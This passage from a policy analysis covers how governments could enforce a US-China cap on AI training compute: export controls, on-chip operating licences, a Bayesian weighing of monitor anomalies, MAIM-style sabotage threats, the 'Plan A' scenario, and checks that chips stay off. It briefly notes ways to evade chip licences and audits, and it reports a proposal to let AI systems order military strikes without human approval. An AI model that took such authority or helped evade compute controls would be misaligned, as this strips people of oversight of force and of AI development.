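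These figures count chips, so they probably understate how much China still depends on Nvidia for computing power, a distinction Li (2026) also draws in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei's chairman admits that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's best and that demand exceeds supply. IDC did not specify whether it counted smuggled chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

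A more basic difficulty is that the United States has already used most of this penalty. By early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Before Washington could threaten to stop these sales, it would have to allow them again as part of an agreement, and Congress is moving to tighten the restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have attached to the annual defence bill, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger say in changes to export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If a president cannot lift a penalty, the violator has little reason to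 return to compliance, which was part of the problem with the sanctions on Iraq.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can close a customer's account within hours. This is the only supply penalty that could stop a run in progress, although a violator would be unwise to conduct a secret run on a rival's cloud. Current American rules work less directly, by controlling deliveries of chips to data centres. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but would need about ten years for one of 10^26 FLOP. A separate bill would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting itself.

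Chip-making tools give the United States and its allies longer-lasting leverage. Huawei's consumer chief says Chinese factories still cannot use the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so its shareholders would bear part of the cost of an embargo. The Match Act, another of the bills, would require American permission before ASML's staff could service restricted machines in China. Refusing maintenance would probably hurt sooner than refusing new machines, but either would take months or years to affect how much compute China has. The Netherlands and Japan could also resist, although the bill directs Washington to impose the controls on their companies if talks fail.

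All these supply penalties work only against China, because China has no AI chips that American developers need. It would have to answer an American violation with something else, such as limits on rare earth exports, which it imposed in 2025. Embargoes are also only partly reversible, since a government can lift one in a day but customers who have moved to Huawei may not come back.

### Operating licences on the chip

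An on-chip operating licence could stop chips that the violator already has. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password for a fixed amount of work:

1. The issuer creates a cryptographic key that unlocks, for example, a certain number of operations on one chip.
2. The chip checks that the key is genuine and starts work, counting the operations as it goes.
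3. When it has used up its allowance, the chip shuts down or runs slowly.
4. The operator must obtain a new key to restore full speed.

The issuer can impose the penalty simply by not renewing the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore calls the licence a controllable pause button, with a central authority that approves or denies renewals. Engineers call the method offline licensing because an operator can carry the licence key to the chip without connecting the chip to a network.

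The size of the allowance determines how fast the penalty works. Suppose each licence covers 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a week's work for an H100 at 40% of full speed. If the issuer stops renewing just after a round of renewals, the example site can still do 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep a prohibited run below 10^26 FLOP, the issuer must stop renewing by about day 22. With monthly licences, a violator that had just renewed could finish the run. Shorter licences work faster but need more frequent renewals, and each renewal is another chance for an error to stop legitimate work.

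Engineers have proposed several ways to build this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests putting the licence in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. It estimates that this could work within a year on chips with three common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Attackers with expensive equipment might defeat the licence on one chip but would struggle to do so on thousands. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could evade it more simply by never installing the new firmware.

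*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version, with thousands of small security blocks spread throughout the chip so that an attacker cannot simply remove one. Such a chip would take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer. A flaw in the blocks could also stop permitted work. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) adds that the mechanism must be open source and auditable, so that rivals do not have to trust each other's engineers.

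Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expected robust on-chip controls to need two to five more years, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. So far, the chip industry has only got as far as tracking. Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its processors are, and the Chip Security Act, the third of the bills, would require some such safeguard on exported chips. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, the version that a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic on-site audits" instead. Rehman objects that an operator who knows the schedule can move chips before the auditors come. Even good tracking shows a regulator where a chip is but does not let the regulator stop it.

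The politics may be harder than the engineering. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches. A licence that Washington alone could refuse would also not cover chips made by Huawei and its domestic competitors, which are a growing share of China's supply. Washington and Beijing would both have to put the mechanism into their own chips and accept that the other could help switch them off.

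### Release from the agreement's limits

If the other measures fail, the injured government can resume the work it had given up. International law already allows something like this, because a material breach by one party to a two-state treaty entitles the other to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. Nobody can block the decision, but it is the hardest of these responses to undo, since a model trained during the suspension still exists afterwards.

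Release could be partial. If the violator had exceeded the cap by 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the injured side might be allowed one run that exceeds it by the same amount. This would limit the violator's advantage without ending the agreement, but it would also produce a second model of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent. The MIRI draft does not list release among its responses, and a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered chips. This fits the draft's premise that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it.

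The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except where they come from the draft.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the user | Reversible? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Up to 5 days in the draft | Very low | Yes | Nobody, but the answer may be false |
| Challenge inspection | 1 day after approval in the draft | One of a limited number of inspections | Yes, except for secrets seen | The accused, if the rule is consensus |
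| Power-off of a suspect hall | Hours | Compensation if the suspicion was wrong | Yes | The host government |
| Suspension of benefits | Days to weeks | The user's own share of the benefit | Usually | Nobody, if the user controls the benefit |
| Cut-off of supplies | Hours for cloud access, months for chips, years for tools | Lost sales | Only partly | Allied suppliers, or smugglers in practice |
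| Lapse of licences | When the current allowance runs out | Lost trust, and possibly retaliation | Yes | Anyone else who can issue a valid key |
| Release from limits | At once in law, later in practice | Much of the agreement's protection | Hardly | Nobody |

### A fault or a violation?

Monitors can report that a check has failed without showing why (the attribution problem). A data fingerprint may fail to match because someone altered the record, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the auditing software misjudged a borderline case. A government will wreck the agreement if it treats every fault as cheating, but it also cannot accept every excuse, because that would encourage violators to disguise cheating as a fault.

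Suppose a site has a 2% chance of cheating in any given month. Its monitors show an anomaly in 95% of the months with a violation and in 10% of the months without one. Out of 1,000 months, 20 contain a violation, and 19 of these produce an anomaly. Of the 980 compliant months, 98 also produce an anomaly. So only 19 of the 117 anomalies, or about 16%, come from real violations.

A second, independent check would flag about 18 of the 19 violations again but only about 10 of the 98 false alarms, so a second anomaly would raise the chance of a violation to about 65%, and a third would raise it to about 95%. If the second check comes back clean, the chance falls to about 1%, lower than before the first anomaly. A compliant government therefore has good reason to welcome a second check, provided it trusts the inspectors with what they will see.

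The second check must be independent of the first. Two power meters on the same faulty cable will fail together, so the second adds no evidence. If half of the false alarms on one meter also appeared on the other, two anomalies would imply only about a 27% chance of a real violation. It would be better to compare a power reading with network traffic records or with an inspector's observations in the hall.

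A violator can also make anomalies less informative by letting equipment deteriorate. If anomalies occur in 30% of compliant months, one anomaly implies a 6% chance of cheating and two imply 17%. The agreement should therefore limit how often a site's monitors may fail and treat persistent failure as a breach in itself.

To decide which response fits which evidence, let B be the benefit of a response if there is a violation and C the harm it does if there is not. The response is worth using if the chance of a violation is above

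C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose any response that stops the prohibited run has a benefit, B, of 100. An inspection that would do harm of 5 if unjustified makes sense when the chance of a violation is above about 5%. For a short power-off, with a harm of 10, the threshold is about 9%, so a single anomaly would justify either. Refusing to renew a whole site's licences, with a harm of 100, requires a 50% chance, or two independent anomalies. Release from the limits, with a harm of 900, requires 90%. A chip embargo does little to a run in progress, so its benefit might be only 20. With a harm of 100, its threshold is 83%, so slow penalties require stronger evidence than fast ones of similar severity.

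| Evidence | Chance of a violation | Responses that fit |
|---|---|---|
| No anomaly yet | 2% | Routine questions |
| One anomaly | 16% | Clarification, inspection, short power-off |
| Two independent anomalies | 65% | Suspension of benefits, refusal of licences for the site |
| Three independent anomalies | 95% | Cut-off of supplies, release from limits |

The numbers are invented, and governments would dispute the 2% starting point most. An American official who thinks there is a 20% chance that China is cheating would raise that estimate to 70% after one anomaly. A more trusting official who starts at 0.5% would reach only about 5%. Negotiators are unlikely to agree on how far to trust each other, but they could agree in advance that two independent anomalies of specified kinds justify a specified response.

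### Who decides

Requiring consensus in a two-member council protects both governments from false accusations, but it also lets each veto its own punishment. The MIRI draft has this problem with inspections, and presumably with findings of violation too. It reduces the effect by letting the United States and China each conduct independent verification and see all the technical body's information, so a veto could block a joint response but could not hide the evidence.

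Majority voting would still leave each member of a two-member council with a veto, because a majority requires both votes. In a larger council it removes the veto, but the two governments that own most of the chips would have to accept being outvoted, and other members might vote according to their trade with the accused. Majority voting can also be slow. The IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026.

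An expert body can act faster and understands the measurements better. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities. In an emergency, the Director-General can also tighten the compute thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so one government can end it by withholding its consent. Both governments must also agree on the Director-General, so either could leave the post empty. Experts can also be wrong, and a technical mistake could cause a diplomatic crisis that no elected leader chose.

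An automatic penalty takes effect unless someone stops it, as UN sanctions on Iran did under the snapback rule. It removes both the veto and most of the delay, so false alarms become the main danger. With 50 declared sites and the monitors described above, a penalty triggered by one anomaly would catch 95% of violations but also hit about five innocent sites every month. Requiring two independent anomalies would catch 90% and hit an innocent site about once in two months. Requiring three would catch 86%, with a false alarm about once in 20 months. Waiting for the extra checks does little harm if engineers can complete them within a day, but if each takes a month, the example site will have finished its run before the second result arrives.

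With on-chip licences, the choice of who may trigger a penalty becomes a choice of who holds the signing keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that a chip's use could require approval from several independent parties. If both governments must sign each renewal, either can stop the other's chips, even over a trade dispute unrelated to AI. If one signature is enough, a violator can renew its own licences. Requiring two of three signatures, with a neutral body holding the third key, avoids both problems as long as that body is honest and neither government can seize or bribe it.

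The rules most prone to false alarms are acceptable for triggering the milder penalties. Either government, acting alone, could be entitled to demand an inspection or a two-week power-off, with compensation for mistakes and a limit on how often it may do so. Before an embargo or the lapse of a whole country's licences, it would be worth waiting for a second anomaly and an expert finding, especially if a short power-off had already stopped the suspected run. But no voting rule can make the accused government open the switchgear. If it refuses, and its own factories can replace the chips that others withhold, the injured side has few peaceful options besides resuming its own training.

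## Threats of sabotage or force behind an agreement

Sanctions and embargoes work only on a government that still needs something from its rivals. A government that broke an agreement and gained a decisive lead in AI might need very little. It might be able to make its own replacements for embargoed goods, or use new weapons to defy whoever imposed the embargo. Advocates of sabotage and force conclude that a violator must expect someone to stop it before it gains that lead.

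Under the earlier formula for deterrence, a response that stops the violator in time can impose a much smaller further loss and still deter. Suppose violating is worth 1,000 to a government, complying is worth 40, and a violation has a 90% chance of being detected and met with a response. If the response comes too late to remove any of the gain, it must impose a further loss of about 1,067 to deter the violation. A response that removes half the gain needs to impose a further loss of about 567, and one that removes all of it needs to impose only about 67.

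### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Because both sides know this, both have a reason not to start such a project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

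The main parties are the United States and China, and each threatens the other. The trigger is a "destabilizing" project, one that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. The response would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to military strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and its milder steps give the rival a chance to back down.

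The 2025 paper also suggests ways to limit a conflict. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. They would put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would make the data centres more transparent, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer service.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would survive long enough to retaliate. But MAIM relies on pre-emption, so Hendrycks and Khoja see no problem if the victim can't tell who sabotaged its project, since the project has stopped either way. That is true of a single attack but less convincing for deterrence, because a government that hides its sabotage can't easily use it to show that it would strike again.

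Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy to disrupt because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that making projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

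### Unclear red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both sides must know where it is. The threatening state must also have credible means of carrying out its threat and a credible will to use them. Finally, the threatened government must stand to lose more than it could gain, and it must take that into account when it decides what to do.

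MIRI considers the red line the main weakness. Fully automated AI research is a very late place to draw it, because a project that gets that far may be close to having a decisive weapon. It also has no clear starting point, because AI takes over research work gradually. A rival that advances in small steps may therefore never give anyone an obvious occasion to strike. Moving the line back to an earlier capability creates other difficulties. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it substantially after the main training run. A model meant for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research.

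Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, enough time to disrupt the recursion. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has brought down the US power grid. Similarly, laws constrain people even when they use vague words such as "reasonable".

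Neither comparison is very reassuring. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, but a foreign government would have to infer from fragments of intelligence that a company had handed its research to AI. When two parties disagree about what is reasonable, a court decides. Washington and Beijing have no such court, so each would decide for itself where the line is and enforce it with its own weapons.

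Under the proposal, states would obtain more transparency by threatening to attack projects that refuse inspection. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but can get them only by threatening the rival over a line it can't yet monitor. The only alternative would be to threaten something else, such as civilian industry, which looks much more like blackmail.

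### Acting on poor intelligence

Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that matters more. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised at how much it had achieved with fewer resources.

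Another reason Arnold expects poor observation is that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying itself creates tension, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. If each side suspects the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

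High stakes make this worse because they can lower the earlier threshold for using a response, C ÷ (B + C). Suppose a government puts the harm of an unjustified strike (C) at 1,000 and the benefit of preventing its own subjugation (B) at 10,000. Under this rule, it should strike if the chance of a violation is above about 9%. In the earlier example, a single anomaly at a monitored site implied a 16% chance of a violation. A government that followed the rule would attack on that evidence and be wrong about five times out of six.

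Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could start a war, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on one another and consider pre-emption even without MAIM, which would at least give them agreed steps and a way to talk. This defence works only if governments would turn to sabotage without encouragement. Wildeford and Delaney question this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Governments currently regard AI training as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. If they would otherwise tolerate each other's projects, urging them to prepare sabotage would create a new danger.

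### Means and will

A government that detects a violation might still be unable to stop it. MIRI expects sabotage to delay most projects without ending them, because developers can resume from saved work and rarely keep all their hardware in one place. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly. MIRI admits that this is a small sample, and people playing a game risk nothing by continuing.

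A delay could still help if the injured side used it to catch up or negotiate. But it removes only part of the gain from violating the agreement, so the threat must include a heavier punishment, as in the formula above. MIRI warns that this would push governments from disrupting the project towards attacking unrelated targets, which carries a greater risk of war.

The risk of nuclear war also makes states less willing to strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose Chinese leaders think that an American project has a 30% chance of ending in American domination, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it. The strike then reduces the chance of domination by 15 percentage points, so if they consider domination and nuclear war equally bad, they should strike only if the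 risk of causing a nuclear war is below 15%. They might instead accept the American lead and hope that it turns out to be small, or that their spies can steal the model.

The United States could make its rivals more likely to yield by fortifying its data centres and threatening massive retaliation for any attack on them. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. A commenter on their article who defended the 2025 paper agreed that a state could try to escape MAIM this way, and called the option plausible though destabilizing.

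A threatened government might also keep racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, including Iskander Rehman, who observe that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and encourage it to choose less dangerous research methods. They add that if the state ignored every warning, its rivals would know that it meant to win whatever the consequences. These effects would slow and expose the race, but only after deterrence had failed.

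An agreement answers the RAND objection better than MAIM alone does. A government that stops under threat alone gets little in return, but under an agreement it gets evidence that its rival has stopped, and perhaps other benefits it would lose by cheating.

Some researchers would rather reduce the need for threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. In the formula, resilience lowers the gain from violating an agreement, because a lead is worth less against a country that can withstand it. No one knows how far a country could prepare for superintelligence.

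### What inspections would repair

The table applies MIRI's conditions to a compute cap with inspections at declared sites, backed by a threat of sabotage or force.

| Condition | Does an inspected cap help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The danger requires crossing the red line | Partly | The cap rules out large training runs, but not better algorithms or many smaller experiments |
| The state can monitor the line | Yes, at large declared sites | Inspectors can measure compute far more easily than a model's abilities, but small hidden sites may escape them |
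| Both sides know where the line is | Yes | 10^26 FLOP is a number, and "destabilizing" is an opinion |
| The threat has credible means | Partly | Declared chips are at known addresses, but copies of a finished model are not |
| The threat has credible will | A little | An agreed finding makes a response easier to justify, but the violator can still retaliate |
| The cost exceeds the gain | Partly | Compliance becomes more valuable, but a decisive lead is still tempting |
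| The threatened government weighs costs and benefits | Hardly | Frightened or ambitious leaders may gamble anyway |

Changing where the red line is drawn would bring the biggest improvements. MIRI recommends drawing it much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for this, writing that transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turned out to be too late as a trigger. The two sides disagree more about whether threats can produce an inspected limit than about the value of having one.

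An instant strike would save only the last 7 of the 81 days that a response took in the earlier example, so it would still come 45 days after the site had finished its run. Inspection would also speed up the response less than one might expect, because even if inspectors noticed the run on its first day, attribution and decision would take longer than the run itself. A government can rely on force to stop a run only if it has decided in advance what evidence would justify using force, and that is hard to decide for an act of war.

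### Force in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement includes rules for sabotage and force under the heading "protective actions". A party may take necessary and proportionate action to stop a state if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. This can include cyber operations and military action against AI hardware, and can target countries that never joined. Peaceful measures should come first, except in an emergency. The parties may not use the clause as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and they must stop once the technical body verifies that the threat has ended.

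MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called, in TIME magazine in 2023, for a moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty clause is better than an unwritten threat because each government knows the conditions when it signs. The clause also avoids the veto that weakens the draft's inspections, because a party can act without the Council's consent.

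But the draft avoids the veto by letting the accuser judge its own evidence. The exception for emergencies could also apply so often that the rule requiring peaceful measures first would rarely matter. The example site could exceed the draft's limit on training within hours, so nearly any violation at a large site is an emergency. And the clause permits an attack without making anyone more willing to launch it, because a president who fears nuclear retaliation will fear it just as much under a treaty.

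Rehman and his RAND colleagues call threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive", and a government that never accepted the agreement's limits could fairly say the same of the draft. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Whether they are right depends on what the AI project would actually do, which is hard for outsiders to see.

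### Plan A: data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario built around "Plan A", which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a rapid takeoff driven by automated AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into secure data centres that both can audit. Under another of the plan's principles, summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the sites that train frontier models publish their methods.

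The threat behind the deal in Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction", which Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a version of MAIM. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. A government that detected cheating would stop sending the messages and destroy the other side's data centres.

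This arrangement makes the threat of force easier to carry out, because neither side has to penetrate the other's home defences. A strike on a building in Mongolia might also be less likely to start a nuclear war than one on a building in Texas. However, Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host buildings that could be attacked.

Forethought's critique concerns what happens if the threat fails. Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030, but the stock of chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. These extra chips are the "dry tinder" of the critique's title. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion (a rapid takeoff in which AI improves AI) about five times faster. The first hundredfold increase would then make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5),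 and the two increases together about 600 times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Detection would have to be almost immediate, because a delay of a few days might let the violator finish the prohibited work, or copy its model and research out of the data centres before they were destroyed. The violator could also prepare to defend the sites and secretly disable the controls on the chips. Forethought suggests forbidding each country any military presence near its own data centres.

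Forethought worries most that governments would be unwilling to carry out the threat. Under mutually assured destruction, a government does not attack because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States had cheated, because China would then lose its own. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and much of the new robotic industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought expects businesses to resist this far more fiercely than Nvidia resisted export controls.

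Such an exchange would also weaken China relative to the United States. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States controls 35% of the world's compute and China controls 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the reach of the threat. The United States holds 80% of these stored chips and China holds 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese leader who discovered American cheating might well prefer to join the race.

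Forethought raises the possible fix of letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but not the false alarms. With the hypothetical monitors from the previous section, even a rule that required three independent anomalies would penalize an innocent site about once every 20 months across 50 sites. That error rate may be tolerable for a two-week power cut but not for a missile strike.

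Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let software advance slowly. This is closer to the compute cap discussed here, and it would avoid a build-up of chips that could drive rapid AI progress if the agreement collapsed. Its drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that do not. Forethought argues for trying this plan first because governments can add chips later, while persuading them to destroy valuable chips would be very hard.

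*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A leaves governments almost no options between argument and destruction. In the scenario, the United States and China disagree about whether to ban a new training method. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi eventually agrees to a mutual ban. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to expose their economies to each other without first agreeing how to settle disputes, and that each would probably reject any procedure the other accepted. A government could also use the threat of destruction for purposes unrelated to AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the mutual destruction on a pretext.

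One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. The reply is reasonable, but neither government may be willing to sign an arrangement just because it improves on the present. The authors seem to know this. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%.

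The AI Futures Project also estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in this scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. That conclusion also depends on how much a violator stands to lose. In the example at the start, a violator also had a 10% chance of escaping any response, and complying was the better choice only if the violator risked a further loss of about 67. The smaller the remaining penalty, the smaller the chance of success must be to make cheating not worthwhile.

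### When inspection reveals targets

Inspection and the threat of force can undermine each other, because what an inspector learns is also useful to an attacker. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this problem explains much of why arms control is rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises the argument as follows: a state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary complies, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the adversary that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst where governments can't monitor each other from outside and inspectors must enter sites used for both permitted and prohibited work.

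Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but they also created a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

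Daley compares AI data centres with missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but it is hard to inspect because it can serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military at different times. An inspector who checks whether a run stayed below the cap might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for military work.

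A believable threat of force can keep a government from signing an agreement at all. Suppose a government values an agreement at 40 before counting the risk that the other side will one day use what inspectors learned to attack it. It puts the chance of such an attack at 10% and its loss from one at 500. The expected loss is 50, so it refuses to sign. If it thought the chance was 5%, the expected loss would be 25 and it would sign. If the other side advertises its readiness to strike violators, it raises that estimate, even if it means to spare everyone who complies. The threat therefore makes both cheating and joining less attractive. After the strikes of 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from its bombed sites.

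How much a declaration helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. Satellites would probably find the example site anyway, so declaring it reveals little about its location. MIRI's draft would reveal more, because it requires governments to declare even very small clusters, which would give each side a nearly complete list of the other's AI chips. A stricter limit therefore requires both more disclosure and a faster response, which worsens this conflict.

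### Limited disclosure, equal exposure and promises not to attack

Daley's main remedy is to let inspectors learn whether the site complies but little else, as far as possible, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected government should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Sealed computers that release only a short verdict would fit this requirement much better than whole-lab inspection. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but according to Daley nobody has shown the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

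An analyst who sees even a narrow verdict every day for years could combine those verdicts with satellite images, power data and hiring records to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. AI makes this kind of inference easier. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears such inferences restricts its data, leaving its partner less certain of compliance. Opponents of the agreement then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. He thinks joint tests of what each monitoring system detects and leaks could slow this cycle but not stop it. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades.

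Limited disclosure helps most with secrets inside a data centre. It can't hide the building, its power lines or the fact that most of a country's chips are there. The alternative for those is equal vulnerability, where each government accepts exposure because its rival is exposed too. Plan A is the extreme version of this. Equal exposure is hard to achieve, though, because the country with more data centres, or an economy that depends on them more, has more to lose. Daley notes that a government that expects a large and lasting lead has little reason to accept even monitoring that only gives its rival warning.

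A promise not to attack declared sites would address the fear more directly. India and Pakistan made such a promise about nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, although each list could guide an attack. Under MAIM alone, declaring chips only makes them easier to hit. An agreement on compute could make declared chips safer by protecting their site for as long as its owner admits inspectors and keeps to the limits. Force would remain a threat against hidden sites, or against an owner that expelled the inspectors and carried on training.

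A government could break that promise in a war over something else, and its rival would know this when deciding whether to sign. The promise is also hard to combine with a fast response, because a protected site could begin a prohibited run long before anyone agreed that it had lost its protection. If the site can switch fewer chips to such a run at short notice, the other side can wait longer before it has to choose between attacking and giving in.

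## How to verify that part of a data centre is off

A government can lengthen its rival's breakout time by getting the rival to switch chips off, provided inspectors can check that the chips stay off. This check is easier than most of the monitoring described so far because inspectors only need to confirm that no power reaches the chips, and they learn almost nothing secret in the process. To find out what running chips compute, they need network taps, trusted computers and some access to code that companies guard closely.

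In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could check that a whole site is off using its power draw, knowledge of its backup generators, and possibly thermal images. To check individual servers, inspectors would need cameras or visits. To show that chips are off, the operator could even remove them and stack them on a table, because AI chips are useless without racks, cooling and networking.

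Under Article VII of MIRI's draft agreement, hardware "must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified" if the technical body finds that current methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" against prohibited use. The technical body doesn't have to prove a violation. In-person inspectors, or another method the technical body approves, would verify that the hardware stays off. The clause might apply widely at first, because Scher and colleagues expect owners to be able to bypass today's remote monitoring. Chips would therefore probably need continuous on-site monitoring or have to stay off until the technology matures. But if the owner's government sits on the Council, it could probably veto the finding.

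A shutdown also leaves some problems unsolved. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, points out that an operator can restart a program elsewhere after its server goes down, and that cutting the power may corrupt the logs. A violator with a copy of a half-trained model could therefore continue training it at a hidden site, and inspectors who cut the power too abruptly might lose the evidence. A country could also replace the lost capacity with new chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months during a pause. At that rate, a country that switched off half its chips would regain its earlier running capacity within six months, unless the agreement also covered new chips.

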